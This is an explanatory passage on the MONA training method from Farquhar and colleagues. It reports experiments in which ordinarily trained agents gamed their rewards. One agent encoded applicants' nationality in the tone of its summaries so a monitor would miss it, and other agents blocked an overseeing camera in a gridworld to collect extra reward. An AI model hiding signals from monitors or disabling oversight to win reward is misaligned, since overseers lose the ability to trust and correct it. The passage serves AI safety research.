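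The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference. This is also an example of a penalty hiding a behaviour instead of preventing it, although the agent avoided naming nationalities even when a programming error rewarded it for doing so.

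The exploit returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In that version, a fixed copy of the model made a decision based on each summary, and the outcome of that decision served as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions.

The third environment was a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Agents trained with MONA learned to push in a single box, while agents trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to a policy that always used this exploit, and the policy unlearned it, so MONA's effect doesn't depend on keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

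### How long a step should be

MONA's protection depends on what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. An action chunk or macro-action therefore counts as one step, however many primitive actions it contains. An option that responds to the state contains many steps, but a designer may still train the choice of that option as a single step.

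Suppose blocking the camera takes 6 moves and pushing in both boxes takes another 14. If each move is a step, the moves that block the camera get no credit for the second box. If one option performs all 20 moves, the exploit fits inside a single step, and its full reward reinforces choosing that option. The overseer can prevent this only by noticing the problem and disapproving of the option. Similarly, if the language model wrote its tests and code in one response, the reward for passing would also reinforce writing trivial tests. Even with separate responses, the model could write code that just returned the answers its tests check for, and MONA does not prevent that.

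The same problem can arise inside an option. If the option's internal policy learns from ordinary multi-step returns, training can still reinforce any exploit short enough to fit within the option, even if the policy over options uses MONA.

A designer can also let credit extend over several steps. If each option lasts k moves and credit covers M options, training can reinforce exploits of up to about M × k moves. In the grid, longer horizons made the exploit more common but helped the agent complete the task when approval was unreliable. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could use a longer horizon without learning the exploit.

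These limits are not strict, because an agent may stumble on a longer exploit if the early steps happen to earn reward or approval for another reason. Short steps also have a drawback, which is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned AlphaGo's famous move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which expert observers at first took for a mistake. They advise making each step short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely shorter than the shortest dangerous exploit. Designers will rarely know the length of that exploit, so they have to estimate it conservatively.
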